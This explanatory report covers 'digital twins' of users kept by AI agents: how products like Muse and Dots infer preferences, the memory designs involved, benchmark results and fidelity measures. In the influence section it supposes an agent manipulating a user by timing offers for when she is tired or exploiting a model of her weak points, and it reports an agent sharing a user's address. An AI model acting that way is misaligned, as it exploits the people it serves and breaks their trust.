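# Digital twins of users in AI agents: how they learn preferences and how they can influence decisions

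## What a digital twin of a user is and what agents do with it

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as sending messages or buying things, as well as answering questions. Many of them now keep a record of the person they work for and use it to guess what that person would want. When the record is detailed enough to predict the person's choices, or to let the agent choose for them, it starts to work as their digital twin.

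Suppose a woman called Ana has an agent that manages her household energy tariff. It has access to her bills, her smart-meter readings and several months of conversations with her. From these it has inferred that she hates unexpectedly large bills, runs the washing machine after nine in the evening, would pay a little more for renewable power, and tends to say yes to things late at night when she is tired. Once a month the agent compares the available tariffs. It can send Ana a recommendation, and it can also switch her without asking because she gave it permission when she set it up.

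The agent's user model is everything it stores or infers about Ana's traits, circumstances, beliefs and preferences. Her profile is the part of that model the agent receives when it answers or acts. A digital twin of a user is a detailed user model of one particular person that a system keeps up to date with data about them and uses to predict what they would choose or to act in their place. Ana's agent has a digital twin of her if it can predict which of two tariffs she would pick and uses that prediction to decide what to show her or what to sign for her.

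### From machines to minds

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. A digital twin of a wind turbine takes in readings from sensors on the real turbine, so that engineers can watch for wear or test a new setting on the model before using it on the machine. Medical researchers applied the idea to organs and patients, so that a doctor might simulate a treatment on a model of someone's heart. Researchers have only recently extended it to minds. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Cognitive Digital Twins* and concede that their own term for the last stage is slightly speculative. But they point out that many of the components already exist: researchers infer people's moods from phones and wearables, companies build chatbots that imitate the dead, and language models stand in for real people in simulations of public opinion.

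Unlike a turbine, Ana can look at a forecast of what she will choose, disagree with it, and choose differently because she has seen it. Greater accuracy is also not always better in a twin of a person. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, compare engineering twins with what they call twin agents, which stand in for an absent colleague at work. A closer match is always better in an engineering twin, but they count it as a failure if a twin agent passes for the real person, and they would never let it commit that person to anything. Bonagiri and colleagues define the field more widely and include systems that make decisions as someone's proxy. Ana's agent, which can switch her tariff, fits only the wider definition.

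That wider definition has four parts. The model has to represent a specific person rather than an average one. It typically updates as the person's behaviour, circumstances or goals change. It represents something mental, such as memory, beliefs, goals, preferences, emotion, ways of deciding or vulnerability to persuasion. Finally, its output has practical consequences, for example when somebody chooses a treatment based on it or a system sends a message in the person's name. Bonagiri and colleagues are concerned that doctors, employers and companies may treat this output as evidence of what the person thinks or wants. They do not claim that such a model is conscious or that it is the person in any sense.

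The definition separates digital twins fairly well from some similar systems. A simulated survey respondent is usually a language model that a researcher has told to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old homeowner with two children. It fails the definition's first condition because no such individual exists. A film service's taste profile does belong to one viewer and does update, but it usually predicts little beyond which title that viewer will click on. This distinction is less sharp than it looks, since preferences are also on the definition's list of mental states. The difference is that a twin covers more of the person, and someone relies on it in more parts of life.

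A chatbot with memory is the most borderline case. If it has stored only that Ana has two children and likes short answers, it has notes about her. It becomes more like a twin as it builds a model of how she decides and what worries her, and as that model begins to influence what she does.

Two other cases are borderline. A clinic might run a simulation once, from old records, and never update it. An energy company that has little more than Ana's postcode and meter readings might fill the gaps with what it has learned about "customers like Ana". Neither is a full twin, but Bonagiri and colleagues want the same scrutiny for both as soon as someone uses them as if they revealed a particular person's mind. They judge a system by what people take it to show about a person and how people then use it, whatever the vendor calls it. That seems right, since few vendors use the word "twin".

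### Predicting a person and acting as that person

The same paper distinguishes the main uses with two hypothetical cases. Diego is a patient with depression whose clinic tries out interventions on a model of him before it changes his treatment, for example to see whether involving his family would help or make him feel betrayed. The model never contacts anyone, so it has an effect only through the therapists who believe it. Maya is a designer whose twin drafts her replies, negotiates her calendar and eventually attends meetings for her. Clients like the quick answers, but the twin also agrees to deadlines that Maya would have questioned.

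Something like Maya's twin already exists. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal company communications. He first used it to help with drafts, then decided to let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it because he could not meet them all himself. Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon*, a Swedish report that draws on the BBC, describes consultancies that build copies of their staff from meetings, documents and messages. Colleagues ask the copy questions, and it can cover part of someone's job during parental leave.

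A proxy action is one that an agent takes in a person's name, whether or not it imitates their voice. The technology YouTuber Matt Robb asked his agent, Meta's Muse, to sell some items online, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb at first thought that the agent had acted without permission. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time" and had assumed that the agent would check with him first.

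Most agents both predict what a user would choose and act on the prediction. Ana's agent, for example, predicts that she would accept a fixed-price tariff and then signs her up for it. How much the prediction matters depends on two settings, which Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish. One is the agent's authority, meaning what it may do on her behalf. The other is its independence, which they call autonomy, meaning how far it can start things unprompted. An agent with a lot of independence but no authority can only keep sending Ana suggestions, while one with full authority but no independence acts only when she asks. An agent with both can change her contract while she is asleep, so it matters a great deal whether she has meaningful human control over it. This means roughly that the agent's actions respond to her reasons and that some person understands those actions and can answer for them.

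Wrong predictions can also harm a user, sometimes without her noticing. If Ana's agent wrongly predicts that she would never consider a night-time tariff and leaves it off the list, she may never find out, whereas she would at least see a new contract if the agent switched her to a bad tariff. Fidelity, which is how closely a twin's answers or choices match those of the person it represents, therefore matters a great deal.

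### Who holds the model

The same model of Ana can sit in different hands, and its effect on her depends heavily on whose.

Ana might hold the model herself, in storage that only she can open. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised a step in this direction with a version, due later that year, that would encrypt the user's data and conversations with a key only the user has, so that Meta could not read them. But holding a model is not quite the same as owning it. Dagens PS reports a dispute over whether the worker or the employer has the right to a workplace twin and the value it creates. Bonagiri and colleagues think ownership is the wrong way to frame the matter and would rather give the person enforceable rights to inspect, correct, restrict and retire the model.

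More often, the company that supplies the agent holds the model and decides how much of it users can see. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, found that people can see little of how most personalisation systems represent them, have limited means to correct errors, and have few practical controls that carry over from one platform to another. Controls vary by product. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can read and correct a summary of its memory. Users of Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI also sells, can ask an agent not to use a piece of information but cannot delete individual memories. They have to delete the whole agent to clear what it has retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

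A supplier also has its own interests. Meta says that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that it plans to charge businesses fees on purchases that Muse helps to arrange. If energy companies paid the supplier of Ana's agent for every switch, that supplier would earn money by switching her even when staying would be better for her. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, warned in CBS News's *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that people may find it hard to tell whether an agent works for them or for a retailer. She noted that shoppers who use Walmart's agent, Sparky, fill baskets almost 40% larger than shoppers who browse normally. That difference doesn't establish that Sparky makes people buy more, because people with more to buy may be more likely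 to use it.

Finally, Ana may never have heard of the twin's holder. Bonagiri and colleagues use "shadow twin" to mean a model of a person built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The builder could use purchased data, workplace monitoring, platform logs or other people's disclosures. An energy retailer might build one to estimate how large a price rise Ana would tolerate before comparing tariffs. She could not correct the model or object to it because she would not know it existed.

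Users may know only partly about a supplier's model, however, and the less they know, the closer it is to a shadow twin. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., found that Muse could read all his text messages after he installed its Mac app, although he believed that he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten may have clicked something, but he would still have known about the model without knowing what went into it, and that is hard to call meaningful consent.

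### What is on the market in late 2026

Muse is the most visible of the new personal agents. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, and RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reported its British launch on November 24. It runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud, works through the apps the user connects, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can act on details that someone mentioned only once. Meta lists "lowering a bill" among its uses, which is close to Ana's case, and says Muse checks with the user before making a purchase or sending an email.

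By late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used Muse, and about a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports an outside estimate that 23% of users were still active after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also quotes Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thinks it is too soon to tell how widely people will let agents shop for them. The usage figures cannot settle this because they cover only six weeks of a free, heavily publicised product.

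OpenAI introduced Dots later in September for its more expensive plans. On December 2 it began opening them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, and to eligible customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A Dot draws the user's preferences from their earlier ChatGPT conversations, and it can book tables, order groceries and draft emails. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. These figures measure the audience OpenAI can offer Dots to, not how many people have one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) names xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as competitors.

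Assistants with memory reach far more people than agents do. ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024. At first, it kept a list of facts, which it saved mostly when the user gave a strong cue. The version that OpenAI describes in *Dreaming* (June 2026) goes through past conversations in the background and synthesises what it learns from them about the user's projects, constraints and preferences, including preferences the user never stated explicitly. It also updates entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

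Few of these products are sold as digital twins. Meta calls Muse a personal agent and gives it a fuzzy, egg-shaped mascot, while Dots look like small puppets. The closest OpenAI's marketing comes to the term is calling Dots digital extensions of their users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*. Sentience, a start-up product that opened to the public in March 2026, is an exception. It draws on a person's emails, Slack messages, notes and social media to answer in their tone and with their opinions. In Fast Company's *I met my AI twin—and now I'm in an existential crisis*, the chatbot version of Sentience's founder says the long-term vision is a digital twin that would eventually act for its owner.

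Muse and Dots partly meet the four-part definition of a digital twin. Each serves one person, updates what it stores, covers that person's preferences and has practical consequences. But their makers describe mostly remembered facts, habits and wishes, which fall short of a model that can forecast how Ana would weigh a lower price against the risk of a bad winter.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

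A model that predicts what Ana will accept can also help someone change what she accepts. Influence is anything that alters a person's decision, including the order in which tariffs appear on a screen. Persuasion is influence through reasons and appeals that the person can recognise and weigh, such as when the agent shows Ana that a night-time tariff would have cut last year's bill. Both can use her profile. Profile-matched influence alters a person's decision by fitting the options, arguments, style or timing to what the profile contains. Much of it is welcome, since Ana would rather hear about renewable power than about a loyalty scheme she does not want.

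Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their deliberation, though scholars dispute exactly where it begins. An agent that waited until eleven at night to make its offer, because Ana agrees to things when she is tired, would be a fairly clear case. She would lose some of her autonomy, which for a person means deciding for reasons they would endorse on reflection. Ana might well endorse accepting an offer because it was cheaper, but probably not because she was too tired to read it. Bonagiri and colleagues observe that the prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming a patient could also help a platform choose the message that exploits that patient most effectively. An accurate model of someone's weak points may therefore be more dangerous than a poor one when its holder has a reason to use it against them.

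## How an agent learns a person's preferences

To predict which tariff Ana would pick, her agent needs a profile of her preferences. She has written down very few of them, so the agent has to infer most of them from things she did for other reasons. It can make mistakes at every stage between the raw data and the finished profile.

### The raw material

Stated answers are the most direct evidence of a person's preferences. An agent can ask Ana during set-up whether she would pay more for renewable power, or it can interview her at length. Recommendation services have long asked new users to rate a few films or products. These answers are easy to interpret, but people tire of questions and don't always pay what they say they would.

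Past choices avoid both problems, since Ana makes them anyway and with her own money. But they don't show her reasons. A record that she chose the cheapest tariff in January looks the same whether she generally prefers low prices or was short of money that month.

People rarely tell a chatbot what they like, but they reveal it unintentionally in their chats. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for help polishing an email that happens to mention their eating habits. Chats also contain a lot that only looks like a preference, such as hypothetical examples that users try out to see what the chatbot can do, and pasted messages that other people wrote.

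Screen activity is the broadest source. An agent that takes screenshots can capture Ana's emails, her budget spreadsheet and the price comparison she abandoned halfway through. It will also capture advertisements and junk mail, which aren't evidence of her preferences.

### From screenshots to sentences

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method for turning this material into a profile. Its General User Model stores what it infers about the person as plain English sentences, called propositions. These can be about anything, including what the person is doing this minute, what they know, and what they worry about.

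The process starts with an observation, such as an email or a batch of screenshots that a vision model has turned into text. A language model then does a privacy check. It looks up what the system already holds about the person's sharing habits and determines whether the person is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it is about, who would receive it, and whether it should go through. If the person types a banking password and has never shared one with anybody, the check should block that observation.

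Whatever passes the check goes to a language model, which writes out its reasoning and then the proposition. From screenshots of someone switching between a draft paper and a cooking video, the model produced "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." It also gives each proposition a confidence score for how likely it is to be true and a decay score for how quickly it will become outdated. Both scores run from 1 to 10, though the system can rescale them to a maximum of 1. The decay score is needed because "is eating ice cream" becomes outdated sooner than "is a PhD student".

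When an application needs to know something about the person, the system searches the propositions for words that match the request. It multiplies each one's relevance by

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

so that older sentences count for less. With a decay score of 0.1, a sentence keeps about 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week. With a score of 0.6 it keeps 30% after a day and practically nothing after a week. (One passage in the paper describes the scale the other way round, with 1.0 for lasting facts, but in the formula a higher score means faster fading.) The search also favours variety, so that it doesn't return five versions of the same sentence, and an application can switch the fading off.

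In the last step, revision, the system searches for old propositions related to each new one, and a language model rewrites them together. In the paper's example, the proposition about recipes while writing had a confidence of 6 out of 10, as did a new one saying that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and gave the result 10 out of 10. It assigned this score without a formula, and in other cases two weak pieces of evidence might not justify full confidence.

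### How the General User Model did in tests

Shaikh and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, 18 people, most of them from an academic institution, let the system read their last 200 emails and then marked a sample of the sentences it wrote about them as true or false. On average, 76% of the sentences were accurate, and all those with the highest confidence were accurate. A simpler version that couldn't look up or revise earlier sentences scored 74%, which suggests that it isn't hard to say true things about someone from their inbox. But participants preferred the full version's sentences when they compared the two.

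Participants also flagged 7 of the full system's 180 sentences as violations of their privacy. One was surprised to find friends mentioned by name. Another complained that the system had inferred from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the scammer's bait.

In the second test, five people installed Gumbo, an assistant that builds a General User Model from screenshots. All were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. Gumbo observed them for a day without making suggestions, then made suggestions for the next four days. This time 79% of its sentences were accurate. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and about a fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. In one example of how a good profile can help, Gumbo offered a few honeymoon ideas to a participant who enjoys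 planning trips, but didn't plan the itinerary.

An agent would use the confidence scores to decide when to act. The researchers assessed them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth (1 if the sentence is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The Brier score was 0.17 in the email test, slightly better than the score of about 0.18 a system would get by putting 0.76 on every sentence. In the five-day test it was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by putting 0.5 on every sentence. Most of the error came from giving true sentences too little confidence, which is safer than giving false ones too much. Even so, the confidence scores seem to have carried little information except at the very top of the scale.

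Accurate statements about a person's preferences are also not enough to predict what they will choose. "Ana dislikes large bills" and "Ana would pay more for renewable power" may both be true, but the agent still has to work out which preference matters more to her when the green tariff costs £8 a month more. The next section covers whether twins reproduce people's actual answers. The more basic problem is how to infer preferences from choices.

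### What a choice reveals

The standard model of choice between two options is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks option A when A and B are both on offer. The utilities uA and uB are numbers for how much the person values each option, and exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 when A's utility is 1.4 higher than B's and to 0.95 when it is 3 higher, and it falls to 0.3 when A's utility is 0.85 lower. The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Economists call this a logit model. AI developers call it the Bradley–Terry model and use it to train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

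The formula runs from preferences to choices, and an agent needs to go the other way. Suppose Ana's agent considers two possibilities: she wants the lowest bill, or she wants a predictable one. It starts at even odds. Then Ana picks a cheap variable tariff over a fixed one. If she wants the lowest bill, the variable tariff is ahead by 1.4 and she would pick it with probability 0.8. If she wants predictability, it is behind by 0.85 and she would pick it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well that possibility predicted the choice, then rescales so that the two add up to 1:

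P(lowest bill) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If she makes the same choice again, the agent starts from 0.73 and gets

P(lowest bill) = (0.73 × 0.8) / (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3) ≈ 0.88

After two choices the agent is fairly sure of her, and nothing is wrong with the arithmetic.

Now suppose that Ana wants a predictable bill but took the cheap variable tariff because a car repair left her short of money that month. The agent has only two explanations for her choice, and the car repair isn't one of them, so it infers that she prefers low bills. It will keep recommending variable tariffs after her finances recover, and she may not notice the mistake until a cold January brings a high bill.

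The agent does much better if it allows for the possibility that Ana was short of money. Suppose it gives this even odds and assumes that, if she was, she would take the cheap tariff with probability 0.9 whatever she prefers. The probability that she takes the cheap tariff is then 0.85 if she wants the lowest bill (halfway between 0.8 and 0.9) and 0.60 if she wants predictability (halfway between 0.3 and 0.9). One cheap choice now raises the probability that she wants the lowest bill only to 0.59. A second in the same month raises it to 0.62, and further ones barely change it, since the same shortage of money could explain them all. The agent would learn more from asking Ana, or from a choice she made in a month when she had money, than from any number of these.

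Some participants in the email study found that the General User Model made this mistake by inferring too much from a single recent purchase. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example, in which a user says in one conversation that they like concise code and that the current project has to work with Python 3.9. The agent should apply the first remark to every future project and the second only to this one, but a memory that stores them as a single item will retrieve them together.

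### Unstated and changing preferences

Several recent benchmarks measure how well language models make inferences like these. Jiang and colleagues built one, PersonaMem-v2, from the simulated chat histories of 1,000 invented people, who mostly reveal their preferences in passing. A model reads a history and then picks which of four sensible replies to a new request suits that user. Six OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) scored between 37% and 48%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

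Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history to a quarter of its length, made no significant difference. The models could apparently find the relevant passages but failed to draw the right conclusion from them. This may be partly because they relied on stereotypes. Accuracy was 49% when the user's preference was typical of people like them, 42% when it was neutral and 33% when it contradicted the stereotype. An agent with this flaw would treat Ana as an average customer in her postcode when she differs from one. The models were even worse at telling the user's preferences apart from other people's, with an accuracy of 17.5%, which is no better than guessing.

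The models did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones (35% against 40%), but results varied so much between models that this difference is unreliable. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested changing preferences more thoroughly. In one of its histories, a user enjoys intense hiking, gives it up after an injury, and later takes up gentle trail walks. An agent has to work out what this user would want now. Eight models, all using the A-Mem memory system, answered 505 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-5.5 got 40.0% right, Qwen3.6-27B 43.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.4%, MiniMax M2.7 47.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.9%, GLM-5.1 50.4%, Gemma 4 31B 51.1% and Kimi K2.6 51.5%.

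*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out tasks on a simulated Android phone with shopping, food delivery and messaging apps, whereas the tests above have them pick an answer. The agent can't see the user's profile. It receives a log of what the user did, when and where, and a vague instruction such as "order lunch for me today". It can also ask the user questions, which another language model answers using the profile. The table gives success rates for the three proprietary models among the eleven tested, and for the open model that did best on the easier personal tasks.

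| Model | Clear instruction, easy | Clear instruction, hard | Personal task, easy | Personal task, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 70.8% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100.0% | 62.5% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4% | 66.7% | 34.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 94.4% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 9.5% |

The other seven were Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B and three small models specialised in operating phones: UI-Venus-1.5-8B, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and MAI-UI-8B.

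Success here means getting everything right. Claude's average score on the personal tasks was about 0.79 out of 1, so it usually satisfied most of what the user wanted but missed something. Chen and colleagues reviewed its failures by hand and found that Claude had not asked enough before acting in two thirds of them, had met only some of the user's preferences in another 27%, and had plainly misread a preference in just 2%.

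All these models are older than the ones people use at the end of 2026, so current scores may well be higher. The users are also simulated in every case, and an invented person whose preferences come from a list is probably more consistent than Ana. The pattern still suggests that models have trouble interpreting evidence and recognizing when it is missing. The main designs for an agent's memory address these weaknesses to different degrees.

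### Text memory and structured memory

The simplest design puts a page of notes about the user in the language model's prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep such a page. It read the chat history in chunks and rewrote its notes after each one, without knowing which questions would come later. The notes were limited to 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words). Using only these notes, the model scored 55%. The same model scored 54% when trained to read the whole history, and GPT-5-Chat, without special training, scored 46%. So the short notes lost no accuracy and took far less computation to process. Ana could also read and correct such a page.

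When the agent keeps rewriting a page, the old versions disappear. "Ana picks cheap tariffs" might replace a note that said she had always chosen fixed ones until her car broke down. Xu and colleagues tried to fix this with EvoMem, which logs the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence for every revision. The agent can search this log along with its current notes. EvoMem raised scores by just under two percentage points on average across the eight models, though GLM-5.1 did almost three points worse with it. The gain was 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had developed over time, which a revision log should help with.

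A further check found that even without the log, the memory contained all the evidence needed for 92% of the questions about development over time, yet the agent answered only 47% of them correctly. Better storage can't close this gap, which explains why the log didn't help more.

Structured memory sorts information about the user by type. QUMem, the system with the Python example, divides a history into episodes and extracts three types of item from each: facts ("joined a swimming club"), preferences ("prefers swimming classes with a supportive environment") and broader tendencies ("chooses low-pressure places to exercise"). Each item keeps its date and a link to the conversation it came from. When a request arrives, one agent lists what it would need to know about the user, a second searches for it, and a third decides which preferences apply now. For Ana's next tariff, the first agent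 might list her usual choices, her recent ones and any reason for a change, and the second might then find the car repair.

Wang and colleagues tested QUMem on the original PersonaMem, an easier benchmark in which users mostly state their preferences outright. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, QUMem scored 70.6%, against 63.3% for Mem0, 54.5% for Zep and 53.4% for A-Mem, three established memory systems. Its advantage was clearest in tracking changes in preferences and applying stored information to new situations. The advantage was smaller on the simulated phone, where QUMem completed 17.4% of the personal tasks and Mem0 12.8% with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

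### Counting habits

Some preferences are habits, and an agent can learn them by counting, a task that doesn't suit a language model well. If Ana asks for a coffee, the agent could choose the app that has satisfied her most often. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that does this. For each user and type of task, it records how often it tried each option and how often the user was happy with the result. A more sophisticated version uses a bandit algorithm, which adds a bonus to options it has tried less, so that it doesn't settle too early on the first one that worked. The language model identifies the type of task and checks for exceptions, such as the user naming a particular coffee shop, which overrides the habit.

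The test used 50 simulated users, each with one fixed favourite per type of task, over 500 rounds. With Qwen3-30B as the language model, the bandit version chose correctly 84.3% of the time. An agent whose language model received a full log of past successes in its prompt scored 53.4%. Another agent ran the same bandit algorithm but only showed its estimates to the language model and let the language model choose. This agent scored 34.1%, and its language model mostly failed to use the estimates in the prompt.

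When the simulated users had mixed tastes, the lead narrowed to 46.2% against 32.9%. A larger limitation is the amount of data required. At one tariff decision a month, Ana would need more than 40 years to supply 500 rounds. A counter also doesn't record why she chose anything, so it treats a run of cheap choices in a hard winter the same as any others. The method suits frequent, low-stakes choices such as which weather app to open.

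### Agents that ask

By asking a question, an agent can learn in seconds what no amount of history would reveal. But Ana has to make the effort to answer, and her answer discloses something about her. To determine when a question is worth asking, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, value it at the total improvement that the answer should bring to future tasks, minus the effort of answering and the risk of disclosure.

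In their illustration, asking the user a question carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer brings a benefit of 0.05 on each task where the agent uses it. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. But the user only has to answer once, and the agent can reuse the answer. The total benefit equals the penalty after three uses and exceeds it by 0.05 after four. Whether Ana prefers a low bill or a predictable one is this sort of question, because the answer matters a little every month.

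In tests with simulated users over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences that were worth learning fell into this category. An agent that valued only the current task asked users about 5.1% of them, while one that counted future use asked users about 80.3%. But asking about everything left users worse off than never asking. In the phone benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked only 0.4 questions per task, and Seed 2.0 Pro asked roughly twice as many but still did worse, so an agent also has to use the answers well.

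An agent can also use the user's reactions to learn when to offer help. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant whose observation of the user runs on the user's own machine. Coco uses the General User Model to summarise what it observes. It treats accepted suggestions as well timed and dismissed ones as mistimed. Learning from these reactions alone would teach it to make no suggestions, because that would avoid all dismissals. Coco therefore also searches its records for missed opportunities, such as times when the user kept repeating the same operation or turned to an AI for help. In a week-long study with ten people, its timing score (a macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The score rewards offering help when it is welcome and holding back when it isn't.

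But accepting a suggestion, like any choice, depends on the circumstances. If Ana accepts more suggestions when she is tired, an agent that learns its timing from her acceptances could easily and wrongly infer that she most wants to hear about tariffs at eleven in the evening.

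## How closely a twin matches the person, and whether the person can tell

Ana's agent can choose well for her only if her profile leads it to make the choices she would make. Researchers usually test this by asking the same questions of a person and a language model that has the person's profile, then comparing the answers. The same twin can look excellent or almost useless depending on how researchers score the comparison.

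### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure is individual accuracy. It takes the average gap between the person's answers and the twin's, as a share of the whole scale, and subtracts it from one:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap ÷ range of the scale)

An accuracy figure means little unless we know what a twin would score with no information about the person. If Ana rates a green tariff 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin rates it 6, the gap is 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 0.833. But a twin that has no information about her and answers 4 to every question is never more than 3 points off, so its accuracy is at least 0.5.

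Correlation across people measures how well twins capture the differences between people. Researchers take one question and compare everyone's answers with their twins' answers. The correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and 0 if there is no relationship. An energy company needs a high correlation if it wants to know which customers would most like a green tariff. Ana's agent serves only her, so accuracy matters more to her than correlation.

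*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two measures can differ. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, with higher numbers meaning less control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Twins built only from their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the twins with full profiles show which person feels less in control.

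Some researchers instead calculate the correlation across questions for one person. This usually gives a much higher figure, partly because nearly everyone rates certain statements higher than others, and a twin can learn that pattern without knowing anything about Ana.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers ask participants the same questions again, often two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a twin's accuracy is 0.72 and people repeat their own answers 82% of the time, the adjusted score is 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.88. The adjustment is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. But it also raises bad scores. Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' tests, and the same division would turn that into 0.77, so a twin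 with an adjusted score of 0.88 would be only about 0.11 above random answers.

### Twins from interviews and questionnaires

The best-known twins come from *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, by Park, Zou and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer surveys and take part in experiments as that person. The participants did the same surveys and experiments themselves and repeated them two weeks later.

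The study first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its main result was that the agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took it again. In the April 2026 version, the figure is 83% for agents given only the two-hour interview, 82% for agents given only survey answers, and 86% for agents given both. Agents given only demographic details such as age, sex and income reached 74%, nine percentage points below those given only the interview. The interviews and surveys also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups.

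The agents did worse on behaviour than on personality traits. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the updated results as 0.80 for personality traits and 0.66 for economic games. Choosing a tariff is probably more like playing an economic game than answering an opinion survey. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person (*I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*).

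Peng and colleagues raise the more specific objection that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone spends ten minutes talking about their politics, a twin's accuracy in predicting their political opinions doesn't show that it can predict anything else.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) offers a public alternative, with the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, collected in four waves that took each person 2.42 hours on average. The questions include measures of personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and reactions to prices. Twins built from these answers had an accuracy of 0.72 on questions the researchers had held back, and the adjusted figure of 0.88 is based on this result. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real participants. The initial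 tests didn't include twins built only from demographics.

### The same people, new questions

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and hiring algorithms. In total, 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The researchers compared people and twins on 164 outcomes, and repeated the comparison with twins that had less information.

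| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation for a model that knows nothing isn't zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which moved both their answers and the model's.)

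Giving a twin hundreds of the person's answers, instead of demographics alone, raised its accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra answers helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 still means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The highest correlation in any set-up, including those using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

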